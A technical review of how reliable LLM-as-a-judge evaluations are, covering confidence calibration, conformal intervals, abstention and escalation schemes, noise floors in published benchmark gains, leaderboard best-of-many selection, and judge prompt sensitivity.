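Human labels can show how often a judge is wrong, but labelling every answer would make the judge unnecessary. If the judge's uncertainty showed which verdicts were likely to be wrong, people could check those and accept the rest.

### Does a confident judge make fewer mistakes?

A judge's confidence is calibrated if it matches the judge's accuracy, so that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibrated confidence doesn't always help find mistakes. If a judge is right 90% of the time and gives every verdict 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong verdicts look the same as its right ones. Conversely, a judge that gives 99% to its right verdicts and 95% to its wrong ones is badly overconfident, yet a threshold of 97% would catch every mistake. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right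 verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random confidences give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Xie and colleagues used Olympic 2024, their set of 220 answer pairs about the Paris Olympics, and grouped the judges' verdicts by confidence. The judges wrote their reasoning before giving a verdict.

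| Judge | Average confidence | Accuracy at confidence 0.4–0.6 | At 0.6–0.8 | At 0.8–1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.968 | 33% | 63% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.986 | 22% | 63% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.977 | 40% | 56% | 63% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.981 | 20% | 36% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.973 | 0% | 27% | 58% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.978 | 57% | 60% | 67% |

Accuracy rises with confidence for every judge, but each judge's average confidence was at least 0.968, so at most 16% of its verdicts can have had a confidence below 0.8. Checking only those verdicts would miss most of the mistakes, because the judges were still wrong 28% to 42% of the time in the top confidence band.

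Newer judges do better. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC for GPT-6 Astra of 0.89 on RewardBench (ordinary preferences between two answers), 0.91 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on HaluEval (whether the supplied evidence supports an answer). Confident mistakes remain common in some models. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 25% of its errors, compared with 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% for the decision model Jev.

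Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities raised Gemini's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91. Gemini's confidence was at least 0.9 in more than half of the verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped, and averaging exposes such cases. Averaging didn't help Jev, which was rarely confident about a verdict that depended on order.

How well a judge's confidence predicts whether its verdict is correct also depends on the task. Jev's AUROC was 0.84 when both answers had the same style, 0.76 when the worse answer was the more elaborate one, and 0.50, no better than chance, on general answers with no evidence to check against. An elaborate style can mislead a judge into both choosing the wrong answer and being confident in that choice.

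A single, lasting correction to a judge's confidence is also hard to find. Temperature scaling applies the temperature formula to the judge's finished probabilities, using a value fitted on labelled examples. For Jev, the best value was 0.65 on RewardBench, which makes the judge more confident, and 4.45 on HaluEval, which makes it much less confident. On new items from the same benchmarks, the correction improved the HaluEval probabilities but made those on RewardBench and JudgeBench slightly worse, perhaps because Li and colleagues had fitted it on only 64 and 32 pairs.

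### Finding a panel's mistakes without labels

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to predict when a panel's majority vote is wrong. Their method, SCUR, fits a statistical model to the judges' token probabilities and looks for three warning signs: a pooled preference close to 50%, judges whose confidence differs from what the rest of the panel would predict, and probabilities that move when the answers swap places or the instructions change. It converts each sign into a percentile z and combines them:

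risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

One strong warning counts for more than it would in a simple average. For example, percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 average 0.63 but give a risk of 0.71.

On Chatbot Arena, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong on 34% of items, but on only 20% of the half that SCUR rated least risky. On MMLU, the error rate fell from 23% to 6%. The best simpler measures of uncertainty achieved most of this reduction, with error rates of 22% and 8%. Across five benchmarks, SCUR's AUROC was only 0.004 to 0.03 higher than that of the best simpler method.

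When all the judges confidently share a bias, they show no doubt or disagreement for SCUR to detect. Only the changes in order or instructions can then reveal the bias, and only if they affect it. Ba and colleagues report that SCUR is better than other methods at finding errors on which the panel largely agrees.

### Telling the judge how confident the candidate was

Xie and colleagues also tried using the candidate's uncertainty. A model may assign lower probabilities to details it invents, so response confidence could help a judge catch an error it would otherwise miss. They trained Llama 3 8B as a judge, called ConfiLM, on 694 pairs of answers with human verdicts. The training data described each answer's response confidence in words, such as "Highly confident" for an average probability between 0.8 and 0.9. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same pairs without the confidence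 descriptions.

The table gives F1 scores on Olympic 2024. F1 combines the share of a judge's selections that are right with the share of all right selections that it makes, and a perfect score is 1.

| Judge | Overall | Writing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.678 | 0.391 | 0.857 |
| ConfiLM | 0.621 | 0.723 | 0.510 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained without confidence | 0.582 | 0.603 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 0.536 | 0.267 | 0.693 |

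In one writing example, GPT-4o preferred a news report with the wrong match date, while ConfiLM chose an accurate one. The response confidence was 0.72 for the report with the wrong date and 0.87 for the accurate report.

The evidence that the added confidence improves judging on unfamiliar material is weak, although Xie and colleagues conclude that it does so significantly. A score near 60% on 220 pairs has a standard error of about 3.3 points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the gap between two models tested on the same pairs has a similar standard error, so the 3.9-point gap is only about 1.2 standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 220 pairs come from just 50 questions.

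Other changes to the training had effects at least as large. Using 600 examples instead of 694 lowered ConfiLM's score from 0.621 to 0.577. Giving the confidence as numbers instead of words lowered it to 0.505, well below the model trained without any confidence. Xie and colleagues also chose the training settings that scored best on Olympic 2024 itself, which probably inflated both trained models' scores. The two models ended up with different learning rates.

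ConfiLM still led by 4.2 points when both models were trained on 600 examples, though this comparison used the same test questions. On 94 pairs from the same source as the training data, the lead disappeared (0.581 against 0.585).

It is also unclear what ConfiLM learned. The guidelines told the human annotators to consider each answer's confidence along with its correctness, logic and vividness. Confidence here could mean the response confidence, in which case the labels partly reflect information that only ConfiLM received, or the tone of the writing, in which case the labels favor answers that sound confident.

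The confidence labels may also have revealed which model wrote an answer. The same four models wrote the answers for training and testing. On MT-Bench, the average response confidence was 0.78 for InternLM 2.5 and 0.86 or 0.87 for the other three, which puts InternLM's average in a different verbal category from the others. ConfiLM could therefore have learned how good InternLM's answers usually are instead of how to spot invented facts.

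When Xie and colleagues gave confidence information to the six general-purpose judges, which had not had the special training, F1 fell for four of them, including GPT-4o (from 0.678 to 0.653), and rose for two.

### Should a judge see the candidate's confidence at all?

A judge that relies on response confidence may favour a confident falsehood over a correct answer. Suppose one candidate repeats the myth that ice floats because cold things rise, with an average token probability of 95%, while another correctly explains that ice is less dense than water, but in unusual words, with an average of 80%. The judge would lean towards the myth because its average probability is higher.

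Judges can react to how sure an answer sounds. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. Given a reference answer, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form but only 73.7% with the hedges. Human accuracy hardly changed, at 87.3% and 87.0%. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more answers with the hedges than without them, so even among models of that period, not all penalized hedging.

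Hedging could also reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers won 58.6% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo's. When the researchers added hedges only to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

Some of the penalty may come from the wording of the hedges. An answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" reads almost like a refusal. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested GPT-4o mini as a judge in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). In a small pilot, it accepted 95% of correct assertive answers and 60% of correct hedged ones. After the researchers replaced unnatural phrasing, it accepted more than 99.8% of both.

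A preference for assertive answers remained in pairwise comparison. When both answers were correct, GPT-4o mini chose the assertive one over the hedged one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases, although it could have called a tie. A candidate that expressed reasonable doubt would therefore be at a disadvantage against an equally correct rival. But the judge chose an assertive wrong answer over a hedged correct one in only two of another 1,280 cases, all with short factual answers that it could check against a reference.

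A judge can use the candidate's confidence more safely by grading the answer without seeing that confidence, then comparing the two. The Brier score makes this comparison by squaring the difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence scores 0.90, which is worse than a wrong answer at 60% (0.36) or a right answer at 60% (0.16) or 95% (0.0025).

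### Turning a score into an interval

Conformal prediction uses a sample of human grades, called the calibration set, to put an interval around each of the judge's scores. The interval estimates how far the score might be from a person's, which the judge's confidence doesn't measure.

Suppose people and the judge both score 19 answers, and we want an interval that contains the human score 90% of the time. We find the absolute gap between the two scores for each answer and sort the gaps from smallest to largest. With n answers and an allowed miss rate of α, the cutoff is the gap at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th gap is 1.2 points and the judge gives a new answer a 7, the interval runs from 5.8 to 8.2. On a scale of whole numbers, it contains 6, 7 and 8.

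This works because the gap for a new answer of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, from smallest to largest. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th of the original 19 is therefore 18 in 20, or 90%. The result holds however the judge works and however its errors are distributed, provided the new answer is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 20 was equally likely in advance. That condition fails if, for example, the calibration answers come from weak models and the new ones from strong models.

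The 90% coverage is also an average over all answers. If 80% of answers are easy and their intervals always contain the human score, the intervals for the hard answers could miss the human score half the time and overall coverage would still be 90%.

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared nine versions of the method, using the judge's token probabilities to make the intervals wider for some answers than for others. For GPT-4o mini's scores on SummEval, the version they thought best achieved about 90% coverage. On a scale from 1 to 5, its intervals averaged 0.7 points wide for factual consistency but 2.6 points for coherence, so the coherence intervals ruled out very little.

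On four reasoning datasets with about 200 answers each, the same version covered only 84% to 86% of the human scores, and another version covered as few as 69%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the datasets were too small, but the simple recipe above guarantees 90% coverage on average for any calibration set large enough to supply a cutoff, and their random splits met its main condition. Some versions may have departed from the recipe, perhaps by using the same labels to fit a model and to set the cutoff. Extending the intervals to the nearest possible rating brought coverage closer to 90%, or above it, in most cases.

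The middle of the interval can replace the judge's score. For fluency, doing so reduced GPT-4o mini's mean squared error from 3.91 to 0.44. But the rank correlation with human scores was 0.33, hardly better than the 0.32 from averaging the possible scores weighted by their token probabilities. The improvement came mostly from using human grades to correct an error of about two points in the judge's scores. This calibration can't correct a bias in the human grades themselves. As Sheng and colleagues point out, if teachers underrate essays in a certain style, a judge calibrated on their grades may underrate those essays too.

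*Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends conformal intervals to several judges.

### Letting the judge abstain

When an interval is too wide or the confidence too low, the judge can abstain and leave the item to a person. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, set the threshold for abstaining so that the error rate among accepted verdicts has a guaranteed upper limit.

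Suppose at some threshold the judge accepts 100 verdicts in the calibration set, and 4 of them are wrong. The true error rate could be higher than 4%, because the sample may contain unusually few errors by chance. The Clopper–Pearson method finds the highest rate that would still produce 4 or fewer errors at least 5% of the time, which is 8.9%. This threshold therefore meets a limit of 10% with 95% confidence, but not a limit of 5%.

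Before abstaining, the judge in this system searches the web and tries again. With an error limit of 20%, searching raised the share of verdicts that a small judge, Qwen3 8B, could accept on one set of factual questions from 7% to 82%. Under stricter limits, people still had to judge most of the answers. At a limit of 5%, the system accepted at most 21% of verdicts in any of the 32 combinations of candidate, judge and dataset, and 2% or less in most of them. Stronger judges would presumably accept more.

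The proof applies to a fixed pair of thresholds, one used before the search and one after. In practice, the system tries many pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts, which favours pairs that looked good by luck. Badshah and colleagues also offer a stricter version that accounts for this selection effect.

To test the guarantee on changed data, they repeated the web searches three months later. Many of the top results were different, but the average error rate stayed within every limit. This was a mild test because the questions, the candidates' answers and the judge stayed the same. New candidates that make subtler mistakes could raise the error rate without lowering the judge's confidence.

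The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. In the main experiments, another model, Qwen2.5 7B, decided whether each answer matched the reference, and three of the four judges were also Qwen models. If the judge and the labeller make the same mistake, the verdict goes into the calibration set as correct. If this happened with 6 of the 100 accepted verdicts, in addition to the 4 counted as errors, the true error rate would be 10%, but the calculated upper limit would still be 8.9%.

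### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A stronger model can judge the uncertain cases instead of a person. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise used GPT-6's. The confidence threshold was 0.9 for the first two rows and stricter for the third. Jev costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgements and GPT-6 about $12.

| Test pairs | Jev alone | Jev, then GPT-6 if unsure | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost compared with GPT-6 alone |
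|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new test sets (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

Escalation saved the most where Jev was nearly as good as GPT-6. On harder material, it kept most or all of GPT-6's accuracy, but mainly because it sent most of the pairs to GPT-6.

The combination of GPT-6 and Jev can beat GPT-6 alone if the two judges make different mistakes, but wrong labels may account for part of its 1.3-point gain on RewardBench. A person who re-examined 29 RewardBench pairs on which the judges disagreed, without seeing the labels or verdicts, agreed with GPT-6 on 17 and with Jev on 5.

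A threshold that works on one kind of item can fail on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, Li and colleagues' rule gave a threshold of 0.7, based on 96 labelled pairs. Compared with using GPT-5.6 alone, accuracy rose by 0.8 points on RewardBench but fell by 4.8 on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 pairs. They recommend labelling about 100 pairs from the task at hand and choosing a threshold only if a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy loss is within two points. This cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

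Escalation can't fix mistakes that both judges make. Jev gave 2,332 verdicts a confidence of 100%, and about 2% of these contradicted the benchmark's label. Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of them, so sending them all to GPT-6 would have barely changed the accuracy. On the 311 items that at least 10 of 13 other judges got wrong, Jev and GPT-6 each matched the label less than 10% of the time. Many of those labels are questionable, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the benchmark.

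## What re-examination of published benchmarks finds

The noise in a judged benchmark matters for published research if the reported gains are small and the papers don't measure the noise.

### What papers say about their own evaluations

Anand's audit used five search queries, fixed in advance, which found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. A language model read a random sample of 320 and coded 312 successfully. For each question about a paper, it had to quote the passage containing the answer or record "not stated". Of the 312 coded papers, 227 used a judge model to compare systems.

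| What the paper reports | Share of the 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Which model was the judge | 91% |
| The number of items | 70% |
| Any uncertainty (an interval, a standard deviation or a test) | 46% |
| The exact version of the judge | 39% |
| Whether the evaluation ran more than once | 20% |
| Control of the order of the answers | 16% |

The last figure probably looks worse than it is, because answer order matters only in pairwise comparison.

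Anand checked the coding in two ways. A model from another family coded the sample again, and a person coded 30 of the papers without seeing either model's answers. The two models often disagreed about whether a paper mentioned repetition, with estimates of 15% and 29%. The person agreed with the first model on 29 of the 30 papers, finding such a statement in 5 (16.7%) where the model found 6 (20.0%). Cohen's kappa measures this agreement after allowing for chance:

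κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If one coder said yes at random to 5 of 30 papers and the other to 6, they would agree 70% of the time on average, so κ is (0.967 − 0.70)/0.30, or 0.89. For whether a paper reported any uncertainty, κ was only 0.65, which is probably why Anand gives a range of 46% to 67% for that item.

Thirty papers are too few to estimate the rate of repetition precisely, since 5 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 35%. The model's figure for all 227 papers has a narrower interval, from 15% to 25%. That figure may be too high, because it includes papers that called the judge twice only to swap the order of the answers. It could also be too low, because some papers may not have reported repeating their evaluations.

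Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored twelve well-known papers on how fully they describe their evaluations. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact averages deserve little weight.

### Are the reported gains larger than the noise?

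Anand also collected the main improvement that each paper reported on a judged benchmark. This gave 157 usable comparisons. Of these, 60 used scores that Anand could convert to a scale from 0 to 5, 53 used win rates, and 44 used scales that Anand couldn't convert.

The median gain among the 60 was 0.28 points, and the middle half ranged from 0.13 to 0.63. Anand compared these gains with the minimum detectable differences, or floors, from the crossed experiment with nine judges. A floor is the smallest gap that would be statistically significant when measured by one judge in a single run.

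| Item set | Items | Floor, on the 0–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 0.41 |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 0.54 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 0.61 |
| Items chosen to separate candidates | 30 | 1.24 |

The 1.24 is less serious than it looks because Anand chose those items for how widely candidates' scores on them differ, which makes both the real gaps and the noise larger. MT-Bench has the highest floor relative to the spread between candidates when each set contributes 30 items.

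Seventeen of the 60 gains were on MT-Bench, so they can be compared directly with its floor. All 17 were below it. The median gain was about 0.3 points on the benchmark's scale from 1 to 10, and the floor was almost 1 point.

Between 60% and 73% of all 60 gains fall below the floor, depending on whether the floor used is AlpacaEval 2's or Arena-Hard's. Anand treats this as an upper bound, because most of the papers reporting these gains used benchmarks whose floors nobody has measured.

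Win rates gave a similar result. The median gain was 7 percentage points, while the floor with one judge was 10.1 points for 500 items and 9.8 for 805. Of the 53 gains, 37 (70%) were below the floor for their benchmark's size. With two judges, the floors would fall to 7.5 and 7.1 points, and 27 gains (51%) would still be below them.

### What a gain below the floor means

A gain below the floor is unproven but may still be real. Suppose a new method's true gain on MT-Bench is 0.17 points, the median of the 17 gains on the 0–5 scale. A floor of 0.54 implies a standard error of 0.28, so the better model would still score higher in about 73% of experiments with a new judge and new questions. Each such result is weak evidence for the method. Selective publication makes it weaker, because researchers are more likely to write up experiments that showed a gain.

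The floors also depend on Anand's choices, such as using all nine judges instead of the six better ones. Anand doesn't give a floor for those six, but the published variances allow a rough estimate. If only the candidate-by-judge interaction shrinks, MT-Bench's floor falls from 0.54 to about 0.4. For a claim about one particular judge, the interaction doesn't count as error, and the floor is about 0.27. The median gain of 0.17 is below all three floors, but some of the 17 gains might be above the lower two.

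The floor also depends on which candidates are compared. Anand mostly compared different models, whereas a paper about a new training method often compares a model with a modified version of itself. Two such versions probably write in a similar style, so a judge's preferences would affect both scores about equally and mostly cancel out. The true floor for such a pair may be well below Anand's.

Anand tested for false alarms by comparing two sets of answers from the same candidate, where the true gap is zero. The usual method with one judge found a significant difference 2.5% of the time, less than the expected 5%. This is reassuring about generation noise, but the test leaves out the judge-candidate interaction, because a judge can't prefer one candidate to another when both are the same model.

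A gain above the floor isn't necessarily an improvement in quality, either. On the public item sets, answer length accounted for 13% to 17% of the variance between candidates. A method that merely makes answers longer could therefore produce a large, repeatable gain.

In papers that stated both the judge and the number of items, 40% of the gains exceeded the MT-Bench floor, compared with 24% in the other papers. With only 35 papers in the first group and 25 in the second, that difference could easily be chance.

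### Why larger samples can make intervals less trustworthy

Even when papers report an interval, it often reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of items. In Anand's data, resampling the items gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points, while the floors for 30 items were between 0.58 and 1.24.

Messing shows that the usual 95% intervals, when computed from a single judge and prompt, become less trustworthy as a benchmark grows. Three judges scored 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena under five wordings of the instructions, which makes 15 combinations of judge and prompt. The interval from a single combination contained the average result over all 15 about 95% of the time with 100 contests, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

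The reason is that the interval shrinks around the wrong centre. Each combination is a little more generous or severe than the average, and extra contests don't change that. If every contest is a win or a loss, a typical offset of about 1.4 percentage points is enough to explain Messing's result, and the same offset would do much more damage in a larger sample:

| Contests | Standard error from sampling contests | Intervals that contain the target |
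|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 94% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 78% |
| 20,000 | 0.3 points | 37% |

The narrow interval is still correct for a claim about that one judge and prompt. Messing's wider intervals, which account for variation between judges and prompts, contained the target at least 95% of the time.

The target is only the average opinion of three judges, so Messing also checked the verdicts against the human votes. Averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with those votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored answers, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared answers directly.

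### Picking the best of many attempts

Noise also gives developers a way to raise a score without improving the model. Messing cites research showing that 27 private variants of Llama 4 competed on Chatbot Arena before its launch, and that only the best result became public. If all the variants are equally good, the expected boost from picking the best of K is

E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

where each Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the rating. For 27 attempts, the first factor is about 2, so the winner will typically look two standard deviations better than it is.

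Messing estimated this boost in points on the Elo rating scale, which comes from chess. A 41-point lead means an expected win rate of 56%.

| Who decides the contests | Boost with the 4,676 contests | Projected boost with 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges with five prompts, averaged | 32 | 7 |

With more votes, most of the boost disappears for human voters and for the averaged judges, but it remains large for a single judge and prompt.

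The 41-point figure applies only if each attempt can use a different judge and prompt. A developer who runs the benchmark privately could try many combinations and report the one that gave the best result. A leaderboard with a fixed judge prevents this, though a developer could still look for the model variant whose style that judge scores highest.

### Changing only the judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge model and the answers fixed and changed only the judge's prompt. Six models each responded once to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified every response as harmful or not under 12 prompts, giving 28,812 judgements.

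Zhang wrote three versions of each of four types of prompt, all with the same definition of harm. In two of the types, Zhang asked the judge to assess each claim in the response separately, and in the other two, to give one overall assessment. In one type of each pair, Zhang also told the judge that it was a safety expert.

| Model that responded | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest change from rewording within one type |
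|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

Most of the variation came from rewording the prompts, not from changing the kind of assessment or the expert role. The third version usually had the highest rates, whatever the type of prompt. Changes this large can't be due to judge noise, because the judge ran at temperature 0, where repeated verdicts rarely differ, and each rate averages about 400 responses.

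However, the effect comes mainly from copyright requests, whose harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts. No other category, including weapons and cybercrime, varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so they alone could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the average rate across the six models varied. The instructions could reasonably sway a judge on whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful.

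The rankings changed less than the rates. The average Kendall's tau between two prompts was 0.89, so they ordered about one of the 15 pairs of models differently. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt. Zhang reports that the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed between prompts in 84% of resamples of the requests, but a resample counts even if only one of the 12 prompts gives a different order. In the original data, Claude had the higher rate under two prompts and GLM-5 under nine, with one tie. Claude was also judging its own responses in this comparison.

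These results can be reconciled with Messing's analysis of AILuminate, in which prompt wording by itself contributed almost nothing to the variance. Messing also found a substantial prompt-by-judge interaction, in which a new wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient. In a study with a single judge, that interaction looks like an effect of the prompt.

Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show whether 13% or 37% is closer to the true harmful rate for DeepSeek V3. The results show that a harmful rate means little without the exact prompt that produced it, at least on benchmarks with many debatable cases.

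### When the verdict doesn't follow the criteria

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined whether judges follow the criteria in their instructions. Four judges, all now old, compared answers on Arena-Hard Auto, the automated version of Arena-Hard. They rated each pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the verdict from the five ratings and measured how much of the variance it left unexplained:

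| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ 32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ 32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues describe rankings built on such verdicts as largely noise, but unexplained variance can have causes other than judge noise. A judge that consistently rewarded humour, which isn't one of the criteria, would have unexplained variance even if it gave the same verdict every time. The instructions also told judges to weight the criteria by type of question. A judge that did this would give correctness more weight in maths than in poetry, so a single formula for all questions would fit its verdicts badly. Even so, unexplained variance of 90% is hard to explain this way and suggests that the weakest judge's ratings had little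 to do with its verdicts.

The ratings on different criteria were also nearly interchangeable, with most rank correlations above 0.93. This resembles the schoolchildren's ratings of courtesy and honesty, which mostly reflected one general impression. But better models may write answers that are better in every respect, which could explain some of the correlation.

The final step converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, after which the same kind of formula explained 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that the ratings hide the uncertainty. But each model's rating combines verdicts on hundreds of questions, so averaging probably accounts for much of the increase.

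A better reason for caution is that a single rating can't represent circular preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, all three receive the same rating, which hides the pattern. Arena-Hard Auto scores every model against one baseline, so such a circle wouldn't appear in its data.

### What official guidance and current reports say

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-3, a report on benchmark statistics. NIST's summary of the report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, warns that common methods may "fail to accurately quantify uncertainty". The report distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of models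 averaged about 83% on both a table-reading task and a logical-fallacy task, but their results on individual questions were more consistent on the table-reading task.

The report's examples come from 22 models on three benchmarks with known answers, so they show noise from item sampling and generation rather than from a judge. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a companion draft, AI 800-2, on running benchmarks and reporting the results, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026.

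The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives more specific advice about judges in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document says that evaluators should ensure judges' outputs are "validated against human judgements on a representative sample" and should report standard errors or intervals. It lists multiple judges, measures of agreement and prediction-powered inference as options. It also tells evaluators to "pay particular attention to use of non-deterministic auto-graders" and to keep the judge's logs as well as the candidate's.

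The document also recommends several trials per item. If the judge grades each new answer once, those trials capture generation noise and judge noise together, which is enough for an error bar on the average. Measuring the judge's share of the noise requires grading some of the same answers again.

Companies have also begun to publish advice. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method from Google for auditing judges for both bias and inconsistency.

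Reporting practices vary more than the guidance on them. According to Messing, SWE-bench reports scores without confidence intervals, while AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena report intervals that account for item sampling. None of the ten benchmarks in Messing's survey separates out the effects of prompts, temperature or their interactions. In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI calculated intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem and acknowledged that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

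Some recent benchmark papers report how well their judges agree with people or with each other. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, used Claude Sonnet 5 to grade all 396 runs. Three people divided the same runs among themselves and graded them without seeing the model's scores. The model's verdicts matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82. Because only one person graded each run, this figure combines the judge's errors with any inconsistency among the people.

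*SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow the norms of research integrity, used both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to judge 21,600 responses. The judges agreed on 96.3% of the 20,548 responses for which both gave a usable verdict, with a κ of 0.942. Even if they had disagreed on every excluded response, agreement would have been about 92%. Agreement this high limits how noisy either judge can be, because random changes in one judge's verdicts would make it disagree with the other. Agreement fell to 92.4% on prompts that disguised the improper request. Three human annotators who labelled 1,000 of the responses also agreed least on the disguised requests, both with one another and with the judges.
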